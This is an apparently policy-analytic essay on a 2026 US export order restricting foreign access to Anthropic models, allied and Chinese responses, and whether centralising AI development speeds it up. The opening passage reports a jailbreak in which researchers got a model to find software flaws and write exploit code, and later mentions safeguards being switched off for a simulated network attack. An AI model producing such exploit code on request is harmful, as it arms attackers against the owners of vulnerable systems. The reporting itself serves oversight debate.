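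The timing had to do with a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor flaws.

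Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later tested other models on the same flaws, several weaker ones found them too, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot. If so, the order did not keep this ability from China. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but its account is more specific than anything the government published. It also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation shared the view that the safeguards were very strong.

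The legal basis was uncertain as well. The department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public consultation. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things such a letter might control. The model's weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would affect only foreign staff. Dangerous outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use is the hardest to justify, because American law has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to change that.

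On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had held other models to the same standard, what Anthropic had to do to have the order lifted, and who would decide. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, answered some of these questions at a hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that other departments had not reviewed the order because this kind of letter did not require it. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had first raised the matter with the White House, but said, "It wasn't based on a phone call."

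Lutnick said publicly that the government lifted the order because it had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). In practice, Anthropic added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

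A foreign customer cannot tell from any of this which future model might be cut off, or for how long. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit how widely they distribute models. An ally can plan for a published rule, for example by meeting its security conditions in advance, but it can do little about a private letter except keep an alternative ready.

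### What allied governments did

The European Union had more reason than most to feel badly treated. Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order blocked the offer within days (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, challenged reporters to find "a more trusted partner than Europe" (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*, 2026). He called the episode further proof that the EU needed its own technology. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that if the United States could cut off access from one day to the next, its own AI companies would eventually suffer (ICT Business, *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*). The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, urged European states to prioritise control of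 their digital dependencies (*Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

The European Commission presented a package of measures on "tech sovereignty" on 3 June, nine days before the order. The order strengthened the argument for the package, but Bertuzzi notes that European governments still disagree about how far to go and how much to spend.

The EU's next steps were more moderate than its rhetoric. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that after Washington lifted the order, the Commission was looking forward to more talks with Anthropic about Mythos. In the meantime it had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The EU's first substitute for Mythos was therefore another American model, which the US government could also withdraw.

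Other allies asked to be included. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that Washington should involve trusted partners in designing controls, so that those partners apply similar standards rather than have rules imposed on them. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, agreed at the G7 that the United States could lead a coalition on AI. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments were deciding to use American technology where possible and find their own solutions where it was not. Cohere sells to governments that want alternatives to the largest American companies, but Bhadelia's description matches what governments did.

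Japan and South Korea, which joined Pax Silica at its launch in December 2025, were already funding their own AI models before the June order, so their programmes are not reactions to it. South Korea's programme shows how hard it is to develop a model independently. In 2025 the government chose five teams to build a national model from scratch. In January 2026 it dropped one of the strongest, Naver, whose model contained a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

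A rough calculation with invented figures shows why allies would arrange a fallback while still using American models. Suppose an American model is worth $2 million a year more to a European company than the best alternative. An 18-day cut-off costs the company $1 million if it is unprepared, but only $100,000 if it has tested a second model and can switch. Keeping the second model ready costs $90,000 a year, which is worth paying if the chance of a cut-off is more than 10% a year. Abandoning the American model would not be worthwhile even if a cut-off came every year. A defence ministry might lose far more in 18 days and could reasonably decide otherwise.

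### What middle powers can build themselves

Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey examine what a country could do if it no longer trusted foreign suppliers. They conclude that no country besides the United States and China is credibly on the way to building its own frontier models. These two control about 90% of the computing power used for such models and produce all 50 of the top-ranked ones.

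The main obstacle is cost. A cluster of 100,000 chips, which Woodward and Rogoyski treat as the standard unit of frontier computing in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. A one-gigawatt data centre costs almost $40 billion. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a country that paid for one competitive model would need several times as much for the next. The table gives Woodward and Rogoyski's account of some national plans.

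| Country | Main plans | What remains foreign |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each | Chips |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon open models and a planned five-gigawatt campus | American chips, supplied on American conditions |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion for data centres and Arabic models | American technology and the rules attached to it |
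| Japan | Selected models and computing power as a fallback | Much of the supply chain |
| India | Models for Indian languages, used in health and education | Chips and some of the capital |
| Britain | Twenty times as much public computing power by 2030, and a national open model | Frontier models |

Even the larger plans are small by American standards. The EU's gigafactories would hold 400,000 to 500,000 chips in total, while a single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000. Europe also pays roughly twice as much as the United States for industrial electricity. Britain's most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI, draws about five megawatts, at most a twenty-fifth of what a frontier cluster needs. Google DeepMind began in London, but it belongs to the American company Alphabet, and Woodward and Rogoyski count its best models as American.

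A middle power could instead spend less by training a model that only matches older ones. Better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so matching a model that takes $1 billion of compute to train today would take $125 million in two years, even if chips became no cheaper. A middle power could afford that. But if Chinese laboratories stay three to four months behind and keep publishing their weights, a Chinese model of the same ability would by then have been available to download for about 20 months.

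Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that countries control the machines that run their models. For tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, a government could keep copies of open models on its own servers and run its most sensitive work there. They advise keeping the copies locally because another government could close a download site as easily as a paid service. The country would also need people who can test and adapt the models. An order like the one in June would leave it with a weaker model instead of none.

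How much weaker the alternative models are depends on the task. Sorting security alerts and reviewing code do not need the best model available, but for harder work the difference is large. In July 2026, British and American government testers tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Kimi reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest American models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not see the full difference.

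The United Arab Emirates has chosen to accept dependence on American technology and negotiate the terms. It has invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024 and gained access to American chips, but had to accept export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. American control over a scarce technology brought the Emirates closer to the United States because the United States offered a lot in return for compliance. In June, by contrast, it offered its allies nothing.

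### Who uses American and Chinese models

Some critics of the order think it sends customers to China. CEPA argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. It also says China already has the larger share of the global AI market, though whether that is right depends on what one counts.

Longpre and colleagues found that models from Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of new open models on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, compared with about 16% for models from American developers. Models from independent developers and developers in other countries made up much of the rest. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company may download a model many times automatically while another downloads it once and serves millions of people.

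Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek's market share was highest in China (89%), Belarus (56%), Cuba (49%) and Russia (43%). OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in any of the four. This supports the critics up to a point, since Chinese products do well where American ones are missing, but none of these countries is an American ally. Microsoft also estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere, while use in Europe and North America stayed low. DeepSeek's popularity in Africa is probably due more to its being free than to a lack of American products.

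American companies lead by far in paid use, at least among large firms. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Chinese open models handled about 1% of the work that American businesses sent to language models through paid interfaces. Start-ups rely more on open models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2026 survey of founders backed by the American investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of the companies that replied ran most of their work on open models. These companies mostly used American cloud providers or their own machines, so an American company often earned the money even when the model was Chinese.

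Europe's main paid alternative is the French company Mistral. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had warned for two years that Washington might cut Europe off, and The Next Web observes that the order came at an excellent time for him. Mistral aimed for €1 billion of revenue by the end of 2026, but its business is so far mainly regional, with about 75% of its sales in Europe and 30% in France alone (French Tech Journal).

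The best evidence on government projects is an index by the Center for a New American Security. About 70% of the sovereign AI projects it tracks have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. If each project has one main partner, about 56% of all the projects involve an American company. Many governments are therefore buying American chips or software to become independent of American cloud services. Some have also ruled out the obvious alternative, DeepSeek. Australia and Taiwan, for example, barred it from government devices in early 2025.

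Nearly all these figures predate the June order, so they cannot show whether it changed anyone's behaviour. If it did, the effect should appear first among companies that rent models by the month, because they can switch most easily, and later in government projects, which take years to plan.

### The American export programme and its open models

The Trump administration was planning to keep other countries using American technology well before the order. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for American AI to become "the gold standard" and for allies to build on it. In an executive order that month, Trump directed the Commerce Department to set up an export programme for complete AI systems. Groups of companies can propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications, and the government can support those it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

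Complete systems suit governments that cannot assemble the parts themselves, and they compete with what Huawei and Chinese model developers can offer together. They also increase the buyer's dependence. If Washington restricts a model, a ministry that bought a package built round it may lose the whole service, while one that bought only chips would keep working. The department that runs the export programme also issued the June order, so buyers will probably want written guarantees. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest publishing the criteria for restrictions, giving advance notice and exempting allies.

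Open American models would avoid part of this problem, because no government can switch off a copy that a customer already has. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released the weights of Ergo and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests, and by Raschka's measure Ergo was nearly twice as far behind the frontier as Kimi. A government that distrusts Chinese software may accept a delay of three more months, but a start-up that wants the best free model will probably still choose Kimi.

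Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, in late October, so European customers can run a large model from a European developer on their own machines. Neither the American nor the Chinese government can withdraw the model, though customers still depend on American chips to run it.

The United States could also weaken its allies' fallback by restricting Chinese open models. In July 2026, amid reports that the administration was considering this, an association of technology start-ups wrote to officials to oppose it. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need open models as capable as the ones attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. If the American restrictions extended to allies, the US government would control access to both the best closed models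 and the best open ones.

### China's own limits

China may not remain a dependable source of free models either. In June and July 2026, its Ministry of Commerce met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three anonymous sources, says the talks covered both closed and open models, including some unreleased ones. Officials also discussed treating theft of AI technology as a national security offence and limiting who could invest in AI start-ups.

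Chinese legal experts had already discussed a tiered system in May that would keep the most sensitive models inside China, so the American order was probably not the main cause. But two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. Each government was thus considering limits on its own models partly because of what the other's models could do.

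On 16 October two Chinese ministries followed with a milder proposal, draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters, and invited comments until 15 November. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the draft exempts online services, so foreigners could keep using a controlled model through a website, an app or a paid interface. Transferring the underlying technology or installing it on servers abroad could require permission, though open-source releases would get licences automatically. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

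The American order cut foreigners off from a service whose weights stayed in American data centres, while the Chinese draft would leave the service alone and supervise the movement of the weights. For a foreign government, the Chinese approach is less disruptive at first, since nothing stops working. It could matter more over the long run, because having the weights on local servers protects users of a Chinese model from a cut-off. A customer who uses the same model through a Chinese website depends on Beijing, just as a customer of Anthropic depends on Washington.

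Automatic licences suggest that Beijing still wants its open models to spread. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the consultation was under way. But once companies have to apply for a licence, officials can stop granting it automatically whenever a model seems too valuable or too dangerous. If they did, other countries could keep the models they already had but would get no new ones, and within a year or two their fallback would be well behind the frontier.

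### Britain and the atomic bomb

The best-known case of an ally cut off from American technology is Britain after the Second World War. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and in 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly agreed to continue full cooperation after the war. Most of Congress did not know about the agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which prohibited sharing nuclear secrets with any foreign country. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb, which Britain tested off the coast of Australia in October 1952.

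The cut-off clearly influenced the decision. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told colleagues in October 1946 that Britain needed its own bomb because he did not want any successor to be talked to the way his American counterpart had just talked to him. But Britain had already decided in December 1945 to build a reactor that could make plutonium. Its leaders saw the bomb as part of being a great power, and might have wanted their own even if American help had continued.

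The act failed to keep the secret from the main rival, the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949 with help from its spies. Britain did not test one until 1952, so American secrecy held up an ally for longer than it held up the rival. Even so, the United States kept its lead in nuclear weapons and its alliance with Britain. Congress amended the act in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, and the United States and Britain began to share weapons designs. Britain later bought American missiles to carry its warheads.

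Britain had two advantages in building its bomb that a country building AI without the United States would lack. It had scientists who had helped build the first bombs, and its target was fixed. A bomb like the American ones of 1945 was still a formidable weapon in 1952, but an AI model seven years behind the frontier would be nearly useless against a current one, so a country that built its own AI would have to keep spending to catch up.

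In other ways, restricting access is riskier for the United States now than it was in 1946. Britain could not get a bomb from anyone else, whereas a country cut off from American AI can download a Chinese model the same day. America also had no nuclear customers to lose. Anthropic and OpenAI fund their next models partly with revenue from foreign users, so they would lose revenue as well as goodwill if a cut-off lasted years.

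### Satellites without American parts

Commercial satellites are a closer match, because the United States did have customers to lose. In the 1990s two American companies helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches, and Congress feared that the advice would improve China's missiles. From March 1999, it put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. The rules also applied to parts, so one controlled American component could give Washington a veto over where a European company sold or launched its satellites.

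European manufacturers responded by removing American parts from their satellites. The French company Alcatel offered a satellite it called "ITAR-free", after the initials of the American arms regulations, and a Chinese rocket launched one in 2007. The European Space Agency also began to fund European versions of components its members had been buying from the United States.

American manufacturers lost market share in these years and blamed the rules. Some of the loss had other causes, since demand for satellites collapsed when the telecoms bubble burst around 2000 and European competitors were improving. Removing every American part was also hard. American investigators found that satellites sold as free of controlled parts contained some, and Thales Alenia Space stopped offering such satellites in 2013. The next year the United States returned most commercial satellites to the looser civilian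 rules, but kept the ban on exporting them to China.

European software that relies on an American model is in much the same position as a European satellite with an American component. If the US government withdraws access to the model, the whole product may stop working. But the model is technically easier to replace than the satellite component. A satellite maker has to redesign and test hardware that nobody can repair in orbit, while a software company can often connect to another model within days and spend a few weeks fixing what works less well.

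The comparison with satellites fails on the quality of the substitutes and the length of the restrictions. Alcatel could find or commission parts that were good enough, which let it use cheap Chinese rockets. A company that gives up the best American model loses the most valuable part of its product and gains only protection from a future cut-off. The satellite rules also lasted 15 years, long enough to repay the cost of a new design, while the order against Anthropic lasted 18 days.

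Satellite navigation, one of the precedents that Woodward and Rogoyski discuss, may be a better guide to the effect of a short cut-off. The United States never cut its allies off from GPS, but for years it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That was enough for Europe to build Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Galileo did not replace GPS, and most modern phones use both. If the June order remains an exception, allies will probably treat AI the same way, keeping American models for most work and paying for a backup. Further orders without published criteria would give them reason to design systems without American models, as the satellite makers did with American parts.

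## Does centralising AI development speed it up or slow it down?

The order that cut off America's allies in June 2026 also gave the White House leverage over American companies, which now have to guess how the government will react before they release a model. But neither the United States nor China has a national project. The American government has some control over releases and the Chinese government has some over money and chips, but companies in both countries still decide which models to build. If either country moved its companies' compute and staff into one project, it would probably speed up its largest training runs but slow the search for better methods. Countries with less compute have more to gain from centralising.

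### What Washington controls

Trump set out the present system in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026). It invites developers to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access. The public may therefore wait longer than a month. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

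The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, according to a Hoover Institution paper by Koonin. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if a large developer declined to take part. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, which showed developers that the government had other ways to hold up a model.

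In July the government's role seemed to grow. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report based on two anonymous sources, describes the White House deciding which organisations could use new frontier models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own partners. One source expected the White House to take charge of approving these partners through Gold Eagle, a new programme that coordinates the repair of software flaws. An official denied this and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Moonshot released Kimi K3 the same day, and David Sacks, who had left the White House, wrote that "This is how you lose the AI race".

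The administration finished the detailed framework for reviews on 1 August but has not published it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration showed the document to a selected group of technology companies and largely excluded smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release it, arguing that secrecy favours the biggest laboratories. Many small developers may not need a review, since *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports an exemption for lower-cost open models. But without the text, a developer cannot check whether its next model would be exempt.

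In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether companies may share a model with foreign governments. Conner calls the framework a de facto licensing system, as does the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That description is accurate if no company can safely refuse a review, which is hard to know until one refuses.

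Government review before release has probably slowed AI development in the United States very little so far. A company can train its next model while the government examines the last one, so a 30-day review delays each release by a month, but the delays don't accumulate. A month still matters commercially when the gap between US and rival models is so short, because foreign customers compare the models they can use. A longer review, or one whose length companies can't predict, would do more damage.

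### What Beijing controls

China's government does more to direct the supply of money, electricity and chips. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) quotes an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The state plans power stations and data centres together, and since 2022 it has been moving computing to western provinces where land and electricity are cheap. It helps Huawei and other Chinese chip designers through procurement rules and tax breaks, and informally steers state-linked cloud providers away from Nvidia. Companies then compete within these conditions, an arrangement Yu calls "managed pluralism".

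State money is widespread in Chinese technology. Chen (2026) reports in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. These figures cover all industries, and companies such as Alibaba and Tencent can also pay for AI out of their other businesses. Beijing may be closing off another alternative, American investment. According to White's blog post *Eight Days in China*, China's economic planning agency privately told several leading AI companies in April 2026 to refuse American investment unless they had permission.

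None of this has stopped Chinese companies from competing fiercely with each other. Lin (2026) argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as the state has. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek permanently cut the price of V4-Pro by 75%. Companies poach each other's researchers with offers worth millions. More than 30 provincial governments back their own favourites, sometimes against Beijing's priorities. Anhui province's AI plan cites competition with other regions as the reason for its investments.

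Chen and Lin can both be right, because the state's money passes through many national, provincial and city funds that back rival companies. Public ownership can therefore grow without anyone in Beijing choosing between Moonshot's methods and DeepSeek's. Supporters of competition also tend to overlook that the price wars leave Chinese laboratories with little revenue to spend on chips. This means a merger would sacrifice less income in China than in the United States.

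Some observers think Beijing has a firmer plan than this suggests. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, argues that the Communist Party treats AGI and everyday uses of AI as parts of one effort. Local governments began AGI pilot schemes in 2020, and by April 2025 Shanghai had its own official list of AGI subfields. Making AGI a priority is still a much weaker commitment than setting up a centralised project to build it. But Beijing has the legal power to make companies cooperate, and since it already influences who gets chips and capital, it could pool them faster than Washington.

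### What pooling gains

The simplest gain from centralising is a larger training run. Suppose the leading country has 6 units of compute, split equally among four firms, and its rival has 1 unit, split equally among five. The leader's largest project then has 1.5 units and the rival's has 0.2, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. If the rival moves half its compute into one project, that project has 0.5 units and the ratio falls to 3 to 1. If the leader then pools half of its own compute, its largest project has 3 units and the ratio rises to 6 to 1.

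| | Rival does not pool | Rival pools half |
|---|---|---|
| Leader does not pool | 7.5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Leader pools half | 15 to 1 | 6 to 1 |

When *n* equal firms pool a share *s* of their compute, the largest project grows by a factor of *s* × *n*. This factor is 2.5 for the rival and 2 for the leader, because the rival's compute was spread more thinly before pooling. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, as in the earlier lag calculation, ratios of 7.5, 3 and 6 correspond to lags of about nine, five and eight months.

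The leader could get back from 3 to 6 without a national project. If two of its four firms merged, or built one cluster together for a single training run, they would have the same 3 units. The other two firms would keep all their compute, whereas pooling half of every firm's compute would leave all four with only half.

Pooling also saves work that several firms would otherwise repeat. Suppose the leader's four firms each have 1.5 units of compute and use half of it for experiments, and two-thirds of each firm's experiments are the same as everyone else's. Each firm uses 0.5 units on these shared experiments, or 2 units in total. One project could run them once for 0.5 units and save 1.5, a quarter of the country's compute. The true saving would be smaller, since some repetition is useful. Bothe's faulty graphite measurement misled the German nuclear project because nobody there had repeated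 it correctly.

The third possible gain is security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may need the government's help to stop determined states from stealing model weights. One site is easier to guard than four, and one employer can vet everyone to the same standard. But a thief who gets into that site finds everything there. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar but smaller concern about the present reviews, which could gather sensitive details about several companies' models in federal computer systems.

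### What pooling loses

Competing laboratories bet on different methods. If four laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of finding the next important method this year, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. To match that, a single project would need to be almost three times as likely to succeed as any one of the laboratories. In practice the laboratories read the same papers and hire from each other, so their bets overlap and the advantage is smaller. A well-run national project could also keep several teams working on different ideas, but its managers would have to keep funding teams they did not believe in.

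Competition also protects a country from one laboratory's mistakes. When Meta's Llama 4 disappointed developers in 2025, the American lead hardly suffered, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all still improving their models. If Meta had been running the only American project, its setback would have set back the whole country.

Researchers' pay is another difficulty. Some of the best earn tens of millions of dollars, while most federal salaries stop well below $300,000. A government can avoid its own pay scales by hiring contractors, but many researchers would still lose their shares and their freedom to change employers. Foreign researchers might lose their jobs if the project required security clearances.

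Centralising could also reduce the money available for chips. China's spending and the five- to sevenfold gap between the two countries imply that American firms are spending roughly $700 billion to $930 billion on AI in 2026. The Apollo-sized programme that Chessen and Martell proposed in Lawfare would cost about an eighth of that each year, and Congress would probably not make up the difference. A national project would therefore have to use data centres that companies pay for because they expect to sell what the models produce. Any chips the government took for secret training runs would stop earning revenue that could help pay for the next data centre.

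A government could fund AI development without centralising it. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* contrasts AI, whose leading researchers now work in private laboratories, with the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which the government planned. Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme, supported several companies using different technologies and agreed in advance to buy their doses. Two mRNA vaccines were in use by December 2020, while the Sanofi and GSK vaccine arrived about two years later. If the government had funded only Sanofi and GSK, Americans would have waited much longer for a vaccine.

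### Cowen's argument against nationalisation

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, opposed both nationalising AI and slowing it down in an essay for The Free Press in March 2026. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarises his argument that private companies built the strongest models, even in China, where the state is far more powerful. He also argues that governments cannot match these companies' pay and have a poor record with advanced software. If officials took over and ran AI through ordinary procurement, they would destroy the companies responsible for the American lead. Cowen would rather let private companies develop AI as fast as they can and have the military buy the results carefully.

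China is the most persuasive example against centralising AI development. Its government could order the laboratories to merge but has let them compete, and they have stayed close to the American frontier with a fraction of the compute. Companies have built frontier models well, but no government has yet made a serious attempt to build one by itself, so we don't know how badly a state would do it.

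The best reply comes from Aschenbrenner, who wrote two years before Cowen. The joint venture he proposes in Situational Awareness would employ most of the people who built the private models, as contractors rather than civil servants. If he is right that start-ups cannot keep their work from Chinese spies, a slower project that kept its secrets could leave America further ahead.

The joint venture addresses Cowen's point about pay better than his point about software. Government software projects often fail even when contractors do the work. The FBI, for example, abandoned a new case-management system in 2005 after spending about $170 million, partly because it kept changing its requirements. Merging the laboratories would also end the competition between their methods, regardless of who paid the staff.

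The reply therefore depends on theft, and there is little public evidence of theft on that scale. The best-documented ways Chinese laboratories have caught up are distillation and renting chips, both of which American companies and export officials can restrict without merging any companies. Cowen has the stronger argument unless spies are taking much more than outsiders know. That is possible, because a successful theft of weights might never become public.

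NetChoice goes further than Cowen and opposes even a government shareholding in AI firms, though it lobbies for technology companies, which have an obvious interest in that conclusion. All these objections depend on private investors continuing to fund AI companies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue for public ownership of OpenAI and Anthropic if the money runs out because, they say, both companies have put investors ahead of the public they promised to serve. The state would then be replacing investment that had already gone, so much of Cowen's argument about speed would no longer apply.

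### Whether the rival would respond

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes how a country short of chips might centralise. In the scenario, China becomes convinced in mid-2026 that AGI is important and starts sending its new AI chips to a single development zone. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), the zone holds about 10% of the world's AI compute, roughly as much as one top American laboratory. China as a whole remains far behind the United States, but it has one project that can compete.

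The scenario is more favourable to pooling than the worked example, in which the rival's project is only a third as large as the leader's largest firm, mainly because the scenario spreads American compute more widely. With a compute gap of seven to one, China's entire stock would match one American laboratory's only if seven laboratories shared the American total equally. In December 2026 there was no public sign of a zone pooling China's compute. China's laboratories were still competing, and several had been renting chips abroad that could not have been moved to a site in China.

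Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks an American government project could lead China to start the rival project it was meant to beat. After two weeks of talking to people in China, he had the impression that its AI developers were very capable but lacked money and political backing. Most of the people he asked did not know what might change that, but one suggestion was that a prominent project led by the US government would do it fastest, especially if its stated aim was dominance. If so, a quieter approach would better preserve the American lead. If the US government went ahead anyway, Todd thinks it would need much stricter export controls to limit China's response.

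In the table above, pooling doubles the leader's ratio if the rival's decision stays the same, from 7.5 to 15 or from 3 to 6. But if the rival pools because the leader did, the ratio drops from 7.5 to 6, and the leader has taken on all the drawbacks of centralising for a smaller advantage. If the rival is so alarmed that it also increases its total compute by half, its project has 0.75 units and the ratio falls to 4. If the rival was going to do all this anyway, pooling still doubles the leader's ratio, from 2 to 4.

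So it matters a great deal whether China has already decided to pursue AGI. Johnson's evidence suggests that Todd underestimated official interest in AGI, and Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to "win the advantage" in AI. But according to *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, the latest five-year plan gives AGI less than half a sentence in 140 pages. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. China did not respond by centralising its own AI development. This is only weak evidence against Todd, because Genesis did not take over the frontier laboratories and Beijing had less reason to fear it.

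China could also respond by attacking the project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in March 2025 that an American bid for exclusive control of superintelligence might provoke a Chinese cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. They think a Manhattan Project for AGI rests on the mistaken assumption that rivals will "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance". Centralisation increases the risk in one respect, because a single site is an obvious target.

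Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, accepts that the United States could well beat China to AGI by a year or two, and asks what it would do next. If it just watched while China caught up, it would have started a race and gained very little. An American government that wanted a national project would need to plan how to use the lead as well as how to win it.

### The Manhattan Project and the Soviet copies of IBM

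Two state programmes from the last century show that centralisation can succeed or fail. The US Army took over American work on the atomic bomb in 1942 and tested one in July 1945. In the late 1960s the Soviet government replaced the country's incompatible computer designs with a single family copied from IBM's System/360, but the Soviet computer industry never caught up.

The Soviet Union had good reasons to copy IBM. Its institutes and ministries had been building machines that could not run each other's programs. Copying IBM let it use a huge library of existing software, and let its factories and those of its East European allies make compatible machines, which they produced in the thousands. But engineers had to reconstruct each design without IBM's help before a factory could make it. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation, System/370.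 Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the best Soviet computer of the time, had opposed the plan, and original work like his lost support. Historians disagree about how much harm the decision did, because Soviet factories also made poor components and would have struggled with any design.

The Manhattan Project centralised authority and money but kept several technical options open. It developed three ways of enriching uranium and also produced plutonium. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from their reactors would not work in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned for it. They were already studying another design, which used explosives to compress the metal, and they switched most of the laboratory to it. The Soviet planners had no comparable alternative once they had committed their mainframe industry to IBM's design.

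The two programmes also had different kinds of goal. The Manhattan Project could stop once it had a working bomb, while the Soviet computing programme had to catch up with computers that improved every few years. Gwern points out that the American project had no real rival, so its success is weak evidence about whether centralisation wins a close race. Its success did spur the Soviet Union, which had its own bomb four years later.

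*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* adds that the Manhattan model suits a technology with one hard step that a government can stop its rivals from repeating. For the bomb, that step was making enriched uranium or plutonium. If AI is a general ingredient that thousands of companies combine with their own tools and data, no single step is worth hiding. For now, the nearest equivalent is making advanced chips, which the United States can restrict without taking over any laboratories.

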